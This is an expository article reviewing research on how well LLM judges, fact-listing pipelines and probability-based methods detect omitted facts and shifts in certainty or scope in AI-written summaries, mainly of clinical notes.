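A simpler approach is to give an LLM judge the source and its summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete when checked against a list of facts from the consultation, and the other was the same note with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

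Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tried eight versions of a judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note was complete. Some gave a yes or no and others a score from 0 to 10, and each version answered either once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only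 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the version of the judge that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two other versions flagged at least 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

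These results come from one GPT-family model that answered without reasoning first. A Gemini-family model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Letting the GPT model reason raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a smaller set of notes. So judges can detect some omissions, but both models were still much better at detecting additions and alterations, and reasoning widened the gap.

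People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the errors were omissions or false statements. Reviewing messages is a different task from checking summaries, so this result is only suggestive.

### The same weakness outside medicine

Models also struggle to identify missing text when they don't have to judge what is important. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asked which ones were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They graded the models by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the deletions and lists little that is still there. The best model, Gemini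 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

Three of the models were also tested on finding inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had scored 30% on missing lines. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they would stand out in a poem. The clinical notes are a fairer comparison because their additions and alterations were less obvious.

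Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because a deletion leaves nothing for them to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the markers also make the task easier in another way, because the model only has to look up what stood at a known place in the original. A real checker couldn't use such markers, since placing them would require knowing what was missing.

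The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Ordinary file-comparison software could have found every deleted line, but it can't find what a summary leaves out, because a summary rewords its source.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap when models review lists of acceptable answers. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers that researchers had added. The two smaller versions found only 10% and 15% of the correct answers that had been removed. The largest found 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions per list when the lists were already complete. Its higher score may therefore come partly from suggesting more answers rather than detecting which were missing.

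### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by breaking the question "is anything missing?" into many smaller ones. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact.
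4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

The first method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A second method, which used a single long prompt written by an optimizer, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Its prompt also told the judge to list the facts and check each one, although nobody had suggested that approach. The prompt worked well only when the judge was allowed to reason.

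Suppose a hospital runs each method on 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission. The table also includes the best of the eight ordinary judges.

| Method | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 25 | 275 | 46 | 35% |
| Pipeline | 74 | 226 | 19 | 80% |
| Single long prompt | 111 | 189 | 43 | 72% |

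Flagging notes at random would be correct 30% of the time, so the ordinary judge's flags are almost useless. Flags from the pipeline and the long prompt are worth reviewing, but notes that pass either check are not much safer than unchecked notes. About 25% of notes that pass the pipeline and 22% of those that pass the long prompt would still have an omission, compared with 30% before any check.

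Both methods did better on omissions graded critical. The pipeline caught 40% of them and the long prompt caught 59%. The pipeline cost 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for the long prompt, but it shows which fact is missing, so a doctor can check that fact alone. The long prompt produces only a score, so the doctor has to reread the note against the transcript.

Giving a judge the list of facts accounts for less than a third of the pipeline's advantage over an ordinary judge. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired result rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79.

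How the pipeline combines those verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the percentage of listed facts a note contains, so complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. In a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cutoff on the percentage caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

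A system that uses the pipeline still needs a separate check for unsupported claims, because adding an invented fact to a note doesn't reduce the number of source facts in it. The pipeline's coverage score was worse at detecting additions and alterations than each of the eight ordinary judges. The long prompt did not have this problem.

### Where both methods fail

Neither method works when a fact removed from one place in the note is still stated in another. In 57 pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left another full statement of it. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the long prompt flagged four, about as many as it would wrongly flag among 57 complete notes.

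A careful reader would still find the fact in such notes, but nearly always under a different heading. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy list may not see it in a paragraph about the patient's history. These are probably the least harmful omissions in the test. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately to catch them.

The error rates also changed when the researchers tried the methods on 261 notes from their earlier audit of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which the audit had verified no error. The long prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit found errors in far more notes when its judges applied a stricter standard. With a stricter cutoff, the long prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of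 those without a verified error. A hospital would therefore have to set the cutoff using its own notes, and the table above is only a guide to the error rates it might see.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They also built the test notes by listing facts from the transcript, much as the pipeline does when it checks notes, which could favour the pipeline. To address this, they tested a cruder fact-listing method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and it ranked the flawed notes below their twins about as often as the pipeline did. The paper's lead author, a doctor, also judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. An independent replication would be more convincing,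 and the researchers have made one possible by releasing the pairs and prompts.

### Scoring completeness

Checking whether a note has lost one particular fact is different from scoring how complete an answer is. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use this formula:

> comprehensiveness = relevant source facts in the answer ÷ all relevant source facts

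The answer to the woman who asked about tessavan for her 72-year-old father included the trial's length, its size, the average number of attacks in each group and Feld's description of the drug as promising. It left out the age limit and Feld's wish for a larger trial. If all seven facts count as relevant, the answer scores 5/7, or 71%. An answer that included the age limit and Feld's wish for a larger trial but left out the trial's length and size would get the same score, though it would be far more useful to her.

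Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding the missing facts:

- Entailment: a model splits the answer and the sources into atomic claims and looks for source claims that nothing in the answer entails.
- Question answering: a model writes questions about the texts, answers them once from the sources and once from the evaluated answer, and compares the results.
- Direct request: a model reads everything at once and lists which facts the answer covers and which it lacks.

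The researchers checked 50 outputs from each method by hand. The direct request was fully correct in 88% of cases, question answering in 66% and entailment in 48%. Entailment probably did worst because it compares claims without their context.

Two differences may explain why the direct request succeeded while ordinary judges did poorly on clinical notes. Dejl and colleagues asked for two lists of facts instead of a single verdict, which is close to the change that helped Fox and colleagues. Their hand-checked examples also used passages chosen for contradicting each other. In a second dataset with longer texts, question answering did better than the direct request with three of the five models tested. The direct request sometimes failed there because the model didn't recognize a fact reworded in the answer.

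As with faithfulness, the comprehensiveness score depends on the evaluation method. Answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 71% with question answering and 83% with the direct request. Dejl and colleagues think question answering gave lower scores because it divided the sources into more facts.

### Who decides which facts matter?

Models grade importance inconsistently unless they are given a definition of it. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without grading instructions, their agreement was only 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement between two graders reached 0.662, though the comparison isn't exact because that figure comes from a different pair of models and a larger set of details. The results still suggest that if a checker is told only to find "important" omissions, what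 it finds will depend heavily on the model.

Graders who use the same rubric can agree with each other and still be wrong. An outside doctor who applied the rubric to 12 findings from the scribe audit matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three. But when the lead author, also a doctor, reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical and reported missing, only one seemed critical at first, and six did after a second look with more context. All ten seemed clinically relevant.

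The results depend heavily on the threshold. When Fox and colleagues extended flagging to notes that were missing any fact from the next grade down, the pipeline caught 59% of omissions instead of 24.6%. But it also flagged 36% of the complete notes, because good notes often leave out such facts.

Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR learns which information matters from what clinicians have included in past summaries. The researchers collected the original notes and a clinician's summary from each of 5,000 hospital admissions. GPT-5 mini labelled whether each sentence in the notes was reflected in the summary, and the researchers trained a small model to predict those labels. For a new patient, the model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it. An LLM then looks for the top 100 in the AI-written summary and reports those it can't find.

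In a blinded comparison on 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates per admission from OmitEHR and ten from a system that used GPT-5 mini to judge importance.

| Omissions confirmed per summary | OmitEHR | LLM judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| By both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Past summaries were therefore a better guide to importance than the LLM's own judgement. OmitEHR was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary depending on the model. But the clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. They also saw an AI-written explanation of each candidate's context, which may have swayed them, and the test included no deliberately wrong candidates to measure how often they would confirm a false omission.

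The study doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR misses. Finding out would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The 100-sentence limit excludes about half of the sentences whose content appeared in the clinician's summary, although many sentences in hospital notes repeat one another. OmitEHR also learns from clinicians' summaries, so if they routinely leave out an important fact, it will learn to treat that fact as unimportant.

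Most users of general tools have no such archive to learn from, and their needs vary more. A checker that is given the user's question can account for these differences, as Dejl and colleagues' method does by filtering facts by relevance.

### Changing the source to test the summary

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for omissions without a judge. They change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. For example, they might change "excluded people over 65" to "excluded people over 50". The probability should fall if the summary mentions the limit of 65, because it no longer matches the source, and stay about the same if the summary never mentioned an age limit.

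The model doesn't write anything for this test. It reads the summary one token at a time and calculates the probability of each token given the source and the earlier part of the summary. For a summary of *T* tokens, the calculation is:

> L(source) = (1/*T*) × the sum of log *p*(token | source, earlier tokens)
>
> omission score = L(altered source) − L(original source)

Suppose L falls from −1.20 to −1.50 for the summary that includes the age limit and from −1.20 to −1.21 for the one that omits it. Their omission scores are −0.30 and −0.01, so the summary that omits the limit correctly gets the higher score. The full method averages the result over up to three different replacements for the same fact.

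Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this with four open models on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague, such as by changing "nearly three quarters" of schools to "a large share". They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

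The four models scored between 0.764 and 0.825, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.640. When the researchers gave each summary a replacement meant for a different summary, the score for a single replacement fell from 0.71–0.78 to about 0.54. The method was therefore responding to the chosen fact rather than to just any change in the source.

But it also responded to the wording. If a summary copies a phrase from the source, changing that phrase in the source makes the summary less likely even when the meaning stays the same. When Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect with paraphrases and subtracted it, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the original result may come from shared words. This is a serious weakness in a method for checking summaries, which usually reword their sources.

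Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method doesn't identify which facts are important. It needs token probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction faults, although leaving them out changed the results little. For now, the method could serve as a second check that a summary includes a short list of required facts.

### Measuring changes in certainty

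General measures of similarity easily miss the single hedge that separates "tessavan may reduce attacks" from "tessavan reduces attacks." Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, for the clinical summaries and rewrites in *Possible or Definite?* The score stayed around 82% in every condition, even when models kept the original certainty of fewer than half the findings they retained.

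One measure first checks whether a medical finding is still in the output, then whether its certainty has changed, so it counts omissions separately from overstatements. For every 100 findings in the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries for other clinicians omitted 50, kept 23 at the same level of certainty and turned 19 into definite statements. A measure that looked only at the findings still present would have missed the omissions, which were the most common problem.

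The rules that identify certainty rely on a list of 91 words and phrases, so they can miss a hedge that isn't on it. About a third of the expressions in the test were negations such as "no" and "without", which aren't hedges. The published rates combine these with hedges such as "possible", so they don't show how often a hedge disappeared.

Belem and colleagues use an LLM judge to compare two versions of a sentence directly. The judge is given them as text A and text B, without a label showing which is the original, and rates which is more certain on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favor different versions, the pair counts as a tie.

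Older programs scored each sentence separately and rated nearly everything as highly certain, which made changes hard to detect. On 240 pairs that people had also rated, the judge's answers correlated only moderately with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.47, about 0.16 higher than the best older program's.

For whole documents, Belem and colleagues added a step that matches each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewritten text. If a claim has no counterpart, its certainty can't be compared, so this method can miss overstatement caused by an omission. If a summary drops Feld's remark about wanting a larger trial, for example, the drug will seem better established even if every remaining claim is exactly as certain as it was in the source.

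Checklists take fewer resources. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on certainty, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" and "suggests" or presents a preliminary finding as fact. One question, whether the summary still credits claims to the right people or studies, could also catch attribution drift. The questions specify what kind of change to look for, but the judge still has to find it in the text.

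### Measuring changes in scope

A summary can make a claim broader without making it more certain. "Tessavan reduced attacks in 84 adults under 65" and "tessavan reduced attacks in adults" are equally confident, so even a perfect measure of certainty would miss the change. An older test for exaggeration, described in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), would miss it too. The test rates findings on a four-level scale from no stated relationship, through correlation, to causation. It would detect a change from "people taking tessavan had fewer attacks" to "tessavan prevents attacks", but not a change from the 84 adults to everyone with migraine.

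Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope by having two experts code each text by hand. Software could probably look for the same markers, such as generics and the present tense, but it would also flag many harmless sentences. A better test would extract the population, dose, duration and comparison from each finding and check whether the summary keeps them. For tessavan, the details to keep would include adults under 65 with migraine, the 12 weeks and the placebo group. This test would apply the fact-by-fact omission check to the conditions of a claim, and it would require some of the same decisions about what matters.

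*CalBrief* (2026) tests the strength and scope of claims in research briefings that combine several papers. It is a small pilot with 16 sets of papers and 96 human-checked conclusions. In this pilot, explicit rules for matching claims to evidence made models too cautious. A measure that penalized only overstatement would reward that caution. But a summary that describes a well-established result as doubtful can also mislead readers, so a useful test has to count both overstatement and understatement.

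None of these comparisons helps when the source itself overstates its results. For this problem, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, compare a paper's claims with the evidence in its body. They trained a model on more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from machine-learning papers. Eight LLMs assigned the scores used in training, which were adjusted using peer reviewers' comments. A summarizer with access to the full paper could run such a check on an abstract before repeating its conclusions.
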